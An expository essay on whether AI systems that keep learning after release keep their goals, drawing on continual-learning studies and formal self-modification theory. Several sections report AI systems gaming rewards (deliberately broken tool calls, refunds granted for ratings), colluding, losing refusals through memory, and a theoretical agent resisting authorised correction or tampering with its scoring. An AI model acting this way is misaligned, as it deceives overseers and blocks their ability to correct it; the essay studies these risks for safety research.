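# Which goal-stability tools could transfer to continually learning neural systems

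## Continual learning and the older research on self-modifying agents

Continual learning is persistent change to an AI system while people are using it. The change may be in the system's weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output, or in a stored memory that the system reads later. Either way, after six months of use the system differs somewhat from the one its developer tested, and its goals may differ too. Goal stability is the persistence of a stated goal, or of stated behaviours, through a series of such updates. Drift is unintended change in goals or behaviour that builds up over those updates.

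Mostly between 2003 and about 2018, mathematicians and computer scientists worked on a version of this problem. They tried to establish when an agent that can rewrite itself or build successors would keep its goals. The agents in their theorems are very different from the networks in current products, so it is not obvious which of the results, if any, would help a company whose model changes every few hours.

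A network's weights determine its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training or deployment. Reward is a number that a scoring procedure gives to an action during training, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions with high reward more likely. In decision theory, a utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it, and an ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Reward differs from utility because developers apply it from outside, and training on it need not give the network the goal of getting reward, or any goal as definite as a utility function.

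### A coding assistant that learns from its users

For most language models, the developer trains the model, freezes its weights, evaluates the frozen copy and releases it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that freezing the weights means users get the same model that the evaluators examined. To update the model, the developer gathers feedback, then trains, evaluates and releases a new version. In the meantime, the old version learns nothing from the people using it.

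The same essay illustrates the alternative with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. If CodeBot's weights are frozen when training ends in January, it knows nothing about a software library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake on a team's code however often the team corrects it. With continual learning, its weights change slightly whenever a programmer accepts a suggestion, rejects one or types a correction. CodeBot then gets steadily better at the work it is doing, without waiting for a new version.

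CodeBot may also change in ways nobody asked for. Suppose that before release it refuses to write malware, and the evaluators record this. Once it is in use, some users object that they are security professionals and need the code to test their own systems. Many of them are telling the truth. If the training signal is user satisfaction, the updates will favour complying after an objection, and over thousands of conversations the threshold for refusing will shift, even without an attacker. The same weights carry both the safety training and the coding skill, so every update can change both.

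*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from an online forum on AI safety, traces the problem to a loss of control over the training material. Before release, a developer can choose the tasks a model trains on and remove those that reward bad conduct. After release, users supply the tasks, and doing well at them becomes, in effect, a new training objective. The essay compares this to the way people whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody knows how closely a network's generalisation resembles a person's habits. The refusal case does not depend on the comparison, only on a training signal that measures something slightly different from what the developer wanted to preserve.

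### Weights, text memories and distance from the tested version

CodeBot could learn by keeping notes, without any change to its weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems by where adaptation is stored. A frozen system treats every query independently. An in-context system adapts to earlier turns of a conversation but loses the adaptation when the session ends. A storage-based system keeps its weights fixed and writes to an external store that it can read in later sessions. In a parameter-based system, the weights change, and the architecture may change too. The paper counts in-context adaptation as a level of continual learning, but this adaptation matters less for goal stability because it doesn't persist, at least until single sessions run for weeks.

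Their notation covers all these cases. Let *z* be the system's internal state, meaning its weights, its memories and whatever else it carries forward. Its output for an input *x* comes from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* stays at its starting value *z*₀, so the distribution depends only on the input. In a learning system *z* changes, so the same request may produce different behaviour in March and in September. Tests before release examine *p* at *z*₀, but a claim of goal stability covers every later *z* that the system will actually reach, so it is much harder to establish.

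The main difference between text and weights is how easily errors can be corrected. If CodeBot's notes include an instruction to skip security checks, a person can read the instruction and delete it. If the same habit is stored in the weights, nobody knows how to remove it reliably without affecting other learned patterns. For this reason, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term "continual learning" for weight changes and treats memory separately. That definition seems too narrow for questions about goals, because a note that CodeBot reads at the start of every session can change its behavior as persistently as a weight update, and notes are much easier to copy between running instances.

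Updates also differ in how far they can move a system. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that was extensively tested before release, and bounded if something keeps it near that checkpoint. Text memories tend to be bounded and weight updates unbounded, but not always, and both properties are matters of degree. A developer can limit how far each training run may move the weights from the tested copy. Conversely, a store of notes that grows without limit and is shared by thousands of instances could take CodeBot a long way from the behaviour its evaluators saw, even if every note is legible. The developer can still restore the tested system simply by emptying the store.

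### What is in use at the end of 2026

Text memory is now common. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (Hornstein, November 2026) takes as its starting point that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, a coding assistant, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, documents two kinds of memory for it: instruction files written by users, and notes Claude writes from the corrections it receives. Both enter the model's context at the start of each conversation. Anthropic warns that the model treats them as context, not as enforced configuration, so Claude may follow either of two conflicting instructions. It also advises keeping an instruction file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, which incidentally sets a rough bound on the file's size.

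Updating a model's weights from live use is rarer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on its customers' behaviour using reinforcement learning (RL), or training through rewards. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from people working with the current checkpoint. Software turns their responses into rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts all the weights. The team then runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites to look for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours. For Tab, an earlier model that suggests edits, Cursor reported that releasing a checkpoint and gathering enough user responses for another round of training took between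 an hour and a half and two hours. The cycles are short because the method needs data produced by the current version of the model, and data from an older version makes the training less reliable.

Composer closely resembles CodeBot, and it has already drifted. Its reward depended partly on the edits it made, and asking a clarifying question carried no penalty, so training pushed it towards asking questions whenever an edit looked risky. The share of responses containing edits began to fall. Jackson and colleagues noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward. The team had also been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on hard tasks to avoid a bad score. Both were faults of working style, and the team fixed them. The same process also improved the agent. In a live comparison, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in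 users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Still, the mechanism behind the drift is the same as in the refusal example, and a reward that can teach a model to avoid risky edits could teach it to avoid other things.

Whether Composer counts as a continual learner depends partly on the definition. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a provider's ordinary new releases, and each Composer checkpoint is in one sense a small release, with its own evaluation. But the training loop uses deployment data and repeats several times a day, so the model a programmer uses on Friday has learned from what programmers did on Thursday. Composer is better described as speeding up the old cycle of training, freezing, evaluating and releasing than as ending it.

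Elsewhere, adoption is more uneven. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper at that year's ICML machine learning conference, still described deployed language models as "mostly static artifacts". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that some at Anthropic had hoped the problem would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter issue from around September, counted more than 20 startups built around some form of continual learning. It reported that memory and self-revised instructions were already arriving, but that worries about forgetting, data poisoning and rollback were holding back routine weight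 updates. One such startup, Engram, trains models on each customer's own information and supplements the trained weights with structured notes and document search, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. So persistent updates are common, and some specialised products update weights from live use. But models mostly still can't learn a job from a handful of experiences, as a new employee does, without losing older skills.

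### Formal self-modification research

The question behind the formal work is how an agent that keeps finding ways to improve itself can be sure that it won't modify its original goals in undesirable ways. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, pose this question in their survey *Embedded Agency*. They also describe it as a problem of delegation, in which an agent wants to build a more intelligent successor that will pursue the same goals. The first agent has all the power because it decides what to build, but so does the successor, because it is far more intelligent.

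Standard theory barely addressed this because its ideal agent never changes. The usual model is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which at each step takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step. The expectation covers every environment that a program could simulate, and a program *q* of length ℓ(*q*) gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so simpler environments count for more. AIXI sits outside the world it acts on, with fixed channels for actions and observations, and it is uncomputable, so no physical machine could run it. A real agent is smaller than its environment and made of the same kind of parts, which the agent itself or something else can alter. Keeping a goal is a problem only for an agent of this kind.

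Formal research on self-modification typically gave a self-modifying agent an explicit utility function *U* and let it choose its successor deliberately. The agent picks the successor whose operation leads to the highest expected *U*. This favors goal stability, because a successor with different goals would steer the world towards something other than *U*, so the present agent will usually rate it below an equally able successor that shares *U*. To turn this argument into theorems, researchers looked for properties that "tile", meaning that an agent with the property has no motive to remove it from its later self or successor. They ran into Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits how far an agent reasoning by proof can trust a successor that uses the same proof system.

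CodeBot fits these assumptions badly. In the simplest form of its training, an update replaces the weights *w* with *w* + η∇*J*(*w*), where *J* is the expected reward from users, ∇*J* is the direction in which that reward rises fastest, and η is a small step size. No term in the formula represents what the current version of CodeBot would prefer to become. Nobody wrote a utility function into it, and if it has something like goals, people have to infer them from its behaviour or internals. Engineers at Cursor choose its successor, using their evaluation suites.

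The contrast is not complete, because the current policy produces the data for its own next update. The broken tool calls show how current behaviour can prevent its own correction without any deliberate plan. Text memory is even closer to the formal picture, since a model that writes notes for later sessions is writing part of what its later self will act on. Demski and Garrabrant also meant their problem to include an agent that learns over time, as well as one that makes a large improvement to itself.

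Most researchers left this work when trained neural networks became the dominant form of AI. A few continued it, and others now argue for resuming it.

### What it means for a tool to transfer

A tool from the formal work transfers most fully when its guarantee carries over, which happens if the network and its update procedure satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Suppose a theorem guarantees that any developer who puts every proposed update through a certain test has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a harmful one. Such a theorem could hold regardless of the system's internals. If Cursor's engineers ran the test as specified, on the kind of data specified, the 5% limit would apply to them.

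Often a theorem's assumptions don't hold for a neural system, and researchers can reuse only the question it addresses. CodeBot has no written utility function from which to derive its choice of successor, but a researcher can still ask it about a proposed update to itself and record whether it recommends the change. The result applies to one checkpoint and one set of prompts, and it is only as reliable as the experiment. The theorem is not evidence for the result, though it may have helped the researcher decide what to test.

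In the weakest case, only the vocabulary of the older research carries over. An engineer may call tomorrow's checkpoint the "successor" of today's and say that today's "trusts" it, even though today's checkpoint has no part in the decision to update and nobody has tested anything. This usage is harmless among people who know that, but readers of a safety report could mistake it for a result.

The same tool may transfer differently to different parts of a system. The program that installs CodeBot's updates is ordinary software, so its developers could perhaps prove that it never installs an update that hasn't passed a test. That proof would cover the installer, but it wouldn't show whether the test detects changes in CodeBot's goals.

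## Deciding what must stay the same

Before anyone can keep CodeBot's goals stable, its developer has to write down what counts as a goal. Later tests and safeguards will protect whatever is written down and may let everything else change. The developer could try to preserve a utility function, the whole policy, an internal component that scores outcomes, or a list of behaviours such as refusing to write malware. Formal research has mostly focused on the utility function. For a trained network, a list of behaviours is the most workable choice, though it reveals the least about why the system acts as it does.

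### Four candidates

Researchers can try to recover a utility function from a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome *x* has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so choices are more consistent when the means are further apart. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. A simple linear formula could also predict the utilities from the network's internal activity.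 This suggests that the network contains information about the ranking, but doesn't prove that this information drives its choices.

A ranking that fits one set of choices may not fit the next. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with 100 statements, each in seven versions that steadily strengthened the feature that made the outcome attractive. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives and counted how many of the resulting preference curves never fell as the feature grew stronger. For GPT-5.4, 41.3% passed when the model answered directly and 58.6% when it reasoned first. The test is strict, since even a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 counts as a failure, but this many failures are hard to reconcile with one stable utility function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*,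 Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from six models' numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. Those models were estimating a person's preferences, so the result is less direct evidence about the models' own preferences.

A ranking that fits a model's choices well may still have little to do with its conduct. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, translation or other work won a competition. Blind judges favoured work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard did improve their work, which judges then favoured 76.8% of the time. CodeBot could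 therefore keep the same fitted ranking for a year while becoming careless about security checks.

The whole policy is much easier to locate, because the weights determine it. Engineers can compare two versions by giving them the same inputs and measuring how far their output probabilities differ, usually with KL divergence. But a CodeBot whose policy never changed could not learn to use the library released in March. With text memory, fixing the policy also preserves too little, because new notes may change the answer to a repeated request even while the weights stay frozen. Since engineers can only test a sample of inputs, a small average difference may also hide a complete reversal on some rare kind of request.

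A component that scores outcomes would be a more selective target, if the network had one. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports small groups of "value neurons", whose activity predicts the expected value of the model's current state, and "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicts the error in that estimate at each step of reasoning. The value neurons are good predictors of the model's confidence before it answers, so it is doubtful that they encode its goals. The part of CodeBot that estimates whether a program will pass its tests may not be the part that ranks honesty above passing them. A developer could instead build a separate scoring component and freeze it. The developer would then know where the component is, but the rest of the network could still change the inputs it receives. If the network began to represent an attack in the same way as an authorised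 security test, the frozen scorer would rate them equally.

A list of behaviours to preserve requires only tests, not knowledge of where in the model those behaviours arise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows what good tests involve. The researchers first ran unchanged models repeatedly to see how much the scores varied by chance. They then created drift of known strength by training two models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The drift appeared in particular dimensions of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed it. A list doesn't protect behaviours it leaves out, and the model's reasons for its behaviour can change even if it passes every test.

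### What moves, with and without new weights

Most experiments on drift measure behaviours, and many leave the weights unchanged. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied drift both with and without weight changes. To study weight changes, they tested models that had trained on tasks the models generated themselves. All of them became less safe, although the training data did not have to contain anything explicitly harmful. In two models followed over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually.

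Shao and colleagues studied memory in an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model. The agent distilled lessons from three rounds of software tasks into text. With those lessons in its context, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of such requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding an instruction to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

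Memory can also cause sudden changes. Shao and colleagues found that an agent in a simulated customer-service job behaved stably for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and started to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, so a developer watching for a slow decline would have had no warning.

Other work on weights suggests that the training method matters. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 dimensions of behaviour before and after models trained on new tasks. Training on example answers caused the largest and fastest changes, often in safety, factual accuracy and controllability. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers caused much smaller changes. This is only partly reassuring for CodeBot, because its reward comes from users' reactions, and no program can check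 whether a user's satisfaction is justified.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether training before release protects an agent from its later experience. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then kept its weights fixed. In a simulated deployment, the agent kept a history of easy problems, which it could usually solve more efficiently without the tool. After five rounds, tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2% in a version trained by reinforcement learning, and from 59.2% to 28.7% in one trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Both versions started out more accurate than the original model but ended up less accurate than it. They call this "tipping", but in the reinforcement-learning version tool use fell in every round and fastest in the first, which looks more like a steady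 decline.

In another of their experiments, eight agents chose whether to collude, and collusion benefited them only if enough of them joined in. When two or four were enough, collusion spread over three rounds despite training against it. When six or eight were needed, early failures often drove collusion almost to zero. The direction of drift depended on what the environment rewarded, so the same CodeBot could drift in one company and remain stable in another.

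Drift can also occur within a single session. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. The agents then received messages from colleagues and news reports that pushed them towards the opposite goal. The drift score was the share of the budget that an agent invested in line with its goal in a run without this pressure, minus the share under pressure, or zero if the difference was negative. With a plainly worded profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More forceful instructions nearly eliminated the drift.

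Drift returned in most models when Arike and colleagues had the agents pursue the rival goal temporarily before going back to their own. The models drifted more by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying new ones. Most likely, they were imitating the behaviour already in their context, although the evidence for this was only suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test under pressure with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a session in which the weaker GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued to drift in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. These trading experiments change only the context, so they are relevant to continual learning only if the agent saves what happened for later sessions. CodeBot's notes could do this, so even a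 better-trained new version might inherit bad habits from an older version's notes.

### Drift, correction and refinement

Drift does not always lead towards harm. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models 12 tasks in a row, with ten runs for each condition and no change to the weights. Standing instructions told them to favour one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. A program checked each piece of code for a telltale pattern, such as anonymising user records. When told to put efficiency ahead of rechecking login credentials, GPT-5 mini was breaking that instruction in every run by the ninth step. When the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency, it hardly drifted. Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy more readily.

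Whether GPT-5 mini drifted depends on what its developer meant to preserve. It drifted if it was supposed to follow the customer's instructions, but if it was supposed to write secure code, it followed its specification more closely under pressure. The experiment can't settle which description is right, because whoever writes the specification chooses what to preserve.

A developer will want some changes. A model may have bad values at release. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Laws and social norms also change, and users discover failures that evaluators missed. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, therefore describes alignment as a moving target. Apart from an optional memory term, its training objective is to minimise *L*(θ) + λ*R*(π_θ, π_old). *L*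 measures how badly the weights θ fit current preferences, *R* penalises the new policy π_θ for departing from earlier approved policies π_old, and λ sets the balance. The formula makes the trade-off explicit but does not identify which old behaviours should be kept.

The hardest changes to classify are those the system reaches by reasoning about its own values. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo uses the title term for a process in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. His main human example is utilitarians, who start from ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. The process balances simplicity against preserving existing values, which he calls conservatism. An AI that valued both obedience and human morality might settle on doing what people would want under ideal conditions. One that valued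 emotional connection and appearing trustworthy might settle on gaining influence over people.

This conjecture draws mostly on human cases, but it exposes a gap in all four candidates. An agent that once valued honesty for its own sake might now value it only as a means to influence, and still give the same answers to every test. Ngo also warns that the distance between old and new weights poorly measures such a change, since most goals could survive while the relations between them changed dramatically. He suggests that unfamiliar situations may trigger the process, so the behaviour might diverge only in cases nobody had thought to test.

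Developers can't simply forbid an agent from saving conclusions about its goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a capable agent will face situations where its goals conflict or human preferences are poorly defined, and that it will have to reason about what its goals mean. Some of the conclusions it saves will be improvements.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system has improved or drifted. Suppose CodeBot writes attack code in September for a user it would have refused in March. This is a correction if the developer decided in June to serve verified security teams and trained CodeBot to do so, but it is drift if thousands of users simply argued with CodeBot until it stopped refusing. The difference is whether someone with the authority to make the change chose it in advance and recorded the reasons.

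That test works for corrections, which the developer initiates, but it would class every unforeseen refinement as drift. Approval after the event can also be unreliable, because reviewers may have grown used to the new behaviour or the system may have persuaded them to accept it. A reasonable compromise is to treat any unplanned change in a protected behaviour as drift until people have reviewed it against the original reasons for protecting it. This will sometimes delay a real improvement, which seems acceptable for refusals and deference to correction but not for every habit a coding assistant has.

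### A specification for CodeBot

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives a general specification in which the system learns new tasks while a measure of alignment drift stays within a tolerance δ. A single δ could hide a change concentrated in one behaviour, so CodeBot's developer might set separate limits for different behaviours, all measured against the version that the evaluators tested before release.

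| Behaviour | Measure | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to write malware | Share of 1,000 harmful requests it complies with, in ten categories of 100; in half of them the user then claims to be a security professional | A rise of 2 percentage points overall, or 6 in any category |
| Reports its work honestly | Share of 1,000 tasks with a planted test failure in which its final report hides or misstates the failure | A rise of 2 percentage points |
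| Stops when told to | Number of 300 sessions in which it keeps changing files after the user cancels the task | None |

CodeBot's knowledge of software libraries may change without limit, provided that all three behaviours stay within tolerance.

The tests need to be large enough to distinguish real changes from noise. If the release version complies with 2% of harmful requests, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points for 1,000 requests and about 2 points for a category of 100. Each limit is roughly three times its standard error, so chance alone should seldom breach it. Each category needs its own limit because a rise from 2% to 20% in one category adds only 1.8 points to the overall rate, which is within the overall limit. For stopping, no failures in 300 sessions would rule out a true failure rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. These calculations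 assume independent trials and accurate scoring, so the developer should also run the unchanged release version twice and enlarge the tests if the results differ too much.

Comparing each version only with its predecessor would miss gradual change, because forty updates that each added half a point would all pass but together add 20 points. CodeBot also needs to be tested with the notes it carries in use, since Shao and colleagues found a large effect from memory alone. Some of the requests should be new each time, and the saved release version should answer them too, in case the behaviour has changed only in unfamiliar situations.

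If the developer later decides to serve verified security teams, it should amend the first row before training begins and record who made the decision and why. Requests from verified teams would move to a separate test with its own limits, while those from people who merely claim to be security professionals would stay in the existing test.

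## Testing whether the system would choose to keep its goals

The specification for CodeBot records what its developer wants to preserve. CodeBot also has some influence over its own future, for instance through the notes it writes for later sessions. If it would use that influence to keep its goals, it supports the developer's safeguards, but if it would adopt different goals, the safeguards have to work despite CodeBot's efforts to change.

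Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals. An agent uses its current utility function to judge any proposed change to that function. For example, an agent that values proofs of theorems would decline to become one that values poems, because its later self would neglect proofs. The argument doesn't assume that the agent has an instinct for self-preservation or an attachment to its goal.

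Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He also discussed exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions. For example, an agent vulnerable to blackmail might do better, by its present values, if it gave itself a strong aversion to paying and could prove to potential blackmailers that it had done so.

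### When an agent keeps its utility function

The argument assumes that the agent predicts how changing its goals would alter its later behaviour, and that it judges the result by its current goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised these assumptions in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and worked out what happens when either fails.

At each time step, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. In a variant of the model, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, and the utility function determines the policy. The environment responds with an observation. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do.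 Its utility depends only on events in the world, so it has no built-in aversion to self-modification itself.

Everitt and colleagues compared three ways of valuing an action. All have the form *Q* = E[*u* + γ*V*], the expected utility of the present step plus the discounted value of everything after it. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if its current policy will keep making the decisions, even after it modifies itself. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts that the modified policy will make the later decisions.

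Their illustration is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put numbers on this, suppose each time step is one game, the discount factor γ is 0.9, serious play wins 60% of games, and an agent that no longer cares about winning wins 5%. A constant utility of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the original utility function values playing seriously forever at 0.6 × 10 = 6. It values playing the present game seriously and then ceasing to care at 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.05.

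| Agent | Its value for keeping the goal | Its value for switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, so it may switch by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 | Keeps the goal |

The theorems generalise these results. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the constant utility function is an optimal policy, because it achieves the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ). An ignorant agent assigns the same value to a plan whichever modification the plan includes, so even an optimal ignorant agent may damage itself. For a realistic agent whose first policy π₁ is optimal, every later policy π_t that it adopts satisfies *Q*₁(*h*, π_t(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, π₁(*h*)), where *h* is the history so far and *Q*₁ measures value by the original utility function. By that measure, later versions of the agent act as well as the first version would have in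 their place.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal by the original standard, and its successor could be either the original policy or one that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the worse successor has a strictly lower expected value. An optimal policy therefore won't choose it, and the next policy is optimal too. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had earlier shown that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, which is more useful for safety.

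"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of modifications and evaluates them with the current utility function. An agent that lacks either feature can be optimal by its own value function and still perform arbitrarily badly by its original utility function, though not every such agent will.

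"Harmless" also has a narrow meaning here. The equation covers only histories that the agent reaches, so a later policy may contain bad responses to situations that should never arise. A realistic chess agent could still tamper with the program that reports the game's result, since this changes the input to its utility function but not the function itself. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also switch off its own exploration, or its own learning about what people value, if these lower its expected utility.

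Resistance to correction is a serious problem for CodeBot's developer. If the developer decides in June to serve verified security teams, a fully realistic CodeBot would treat the training for that change as a threat to its goals. The developer needs a system that declines to change its own goals but accepts authorised changes to them, and the theorem doesn't describe such a system.

### Small mistakes in choosing a successor

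Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops that assumption and keeps the rest of the model. The agent starts as an "ε-optimiser", meaning that its choice is worth at most ε less than the best available.

Discounting lets a small initial error become a large later one. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1)δ at the start, so an agent can qualify as an ε-optimiser at the start and still accept a successor that will lose up to ε/γ^(*t*−1) at step *t*. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible loss is 10. If ε is 0.1, or 1% of that maximum, the loss can reach about 1 at step 23 and the full 10 at step 45. An agent that remained an ε-optimiser at every step would never lose more than 0.1.

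Errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause a limited loss. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With an error of 0.01 and the same discount factor, that is 0.2. The error doesn't compound because the agent keeps protecting the same slightly wrong goal. Tětek and colleagues found similar fixed limits for inaccurate beliefs about the environment and for discounting the future too heavily.

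These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues proved that some agents come close to the limit, but they say that not every agent will. Their model also leaves out human correction, which could interrupt the decline at any step. But a language model is much more like the imperfect optimiser than the perfect one. A system whose preferences are as inconsistent as those Ajayi and colleagues found in GPT-5.4 may well choose its successors inconsistently too. So even if we had evidence that CodeBot usually makes sensible choices about its own updates, we could infer little from it about where a long series of those choices might lead.

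### Trust between earlier and later selves

Later research has tried to show that an agent can trust its later self without knowing exactly what that self will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at a later moment if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the later one. Trust is always relative to a set of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if the agent trusts its later selves, even when some of the available modifications would remove those properties.

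The same definition can apply to people. When humans are the ones trusting the AI, the question is whether they would have reason to wish it were different. When the roles are reversed, the definition bears on correction, because an AI that trusts humans in this sense has no wish to interfere with their decision to change it or shut it down.

Earlier research on tiling studied agents that reason by proof, which face the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that probabilistic reasoning avoids it. Demski and colleagues build on this by studying agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows UDT takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

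A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why this matters for self-modification. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because paying is now a pure loss. Before the toss, such an agent would like to rewrite itself into one that pays, because it can't trust its later self to do so. A UDT agent would pay anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

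UDT 1.1, one of two versions of the theory, chooses a whole policy at once, specifying which action to take after each observation. It picks the policy π that maximises E[*u* | π* = π], where π* is the agent's own policy and the expectation uses the agent's beliefs from before any observation.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness. For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. If π has a robot rewire its circuits so that it will turn left tomorrow, eff(π) has the robot only pretend to rewire them and then turn left tomorrow anyway. Policy Fairness requires that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility, whether or not they use self-modification to produce it. Without some such assumption, no theorem would be possible, because the environment could penalise agents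 for not modifying themselves.

To prove this, let π_m be any self-modifying policy. Removing the self-modification a second time changes nothing, so eff(eff(π_m)) = eff(π_m). This means π_m and eff(π_m) have the same effective behaviour and, by Policy Fairness, the same expected utility. Since eff(π_m) contains no self-modification, every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative that doesn't modify itself, so the agent never strictly prefers to self-modify.

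Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". A single calculation fixes every action in advance, so there is no later decision for the earlier agent to trust. Real agents can't work out a response to every possible observation beforehand, so they have to think again in new situations. A useful theorem should therefore allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do, a requirement known as the Vingean principle.

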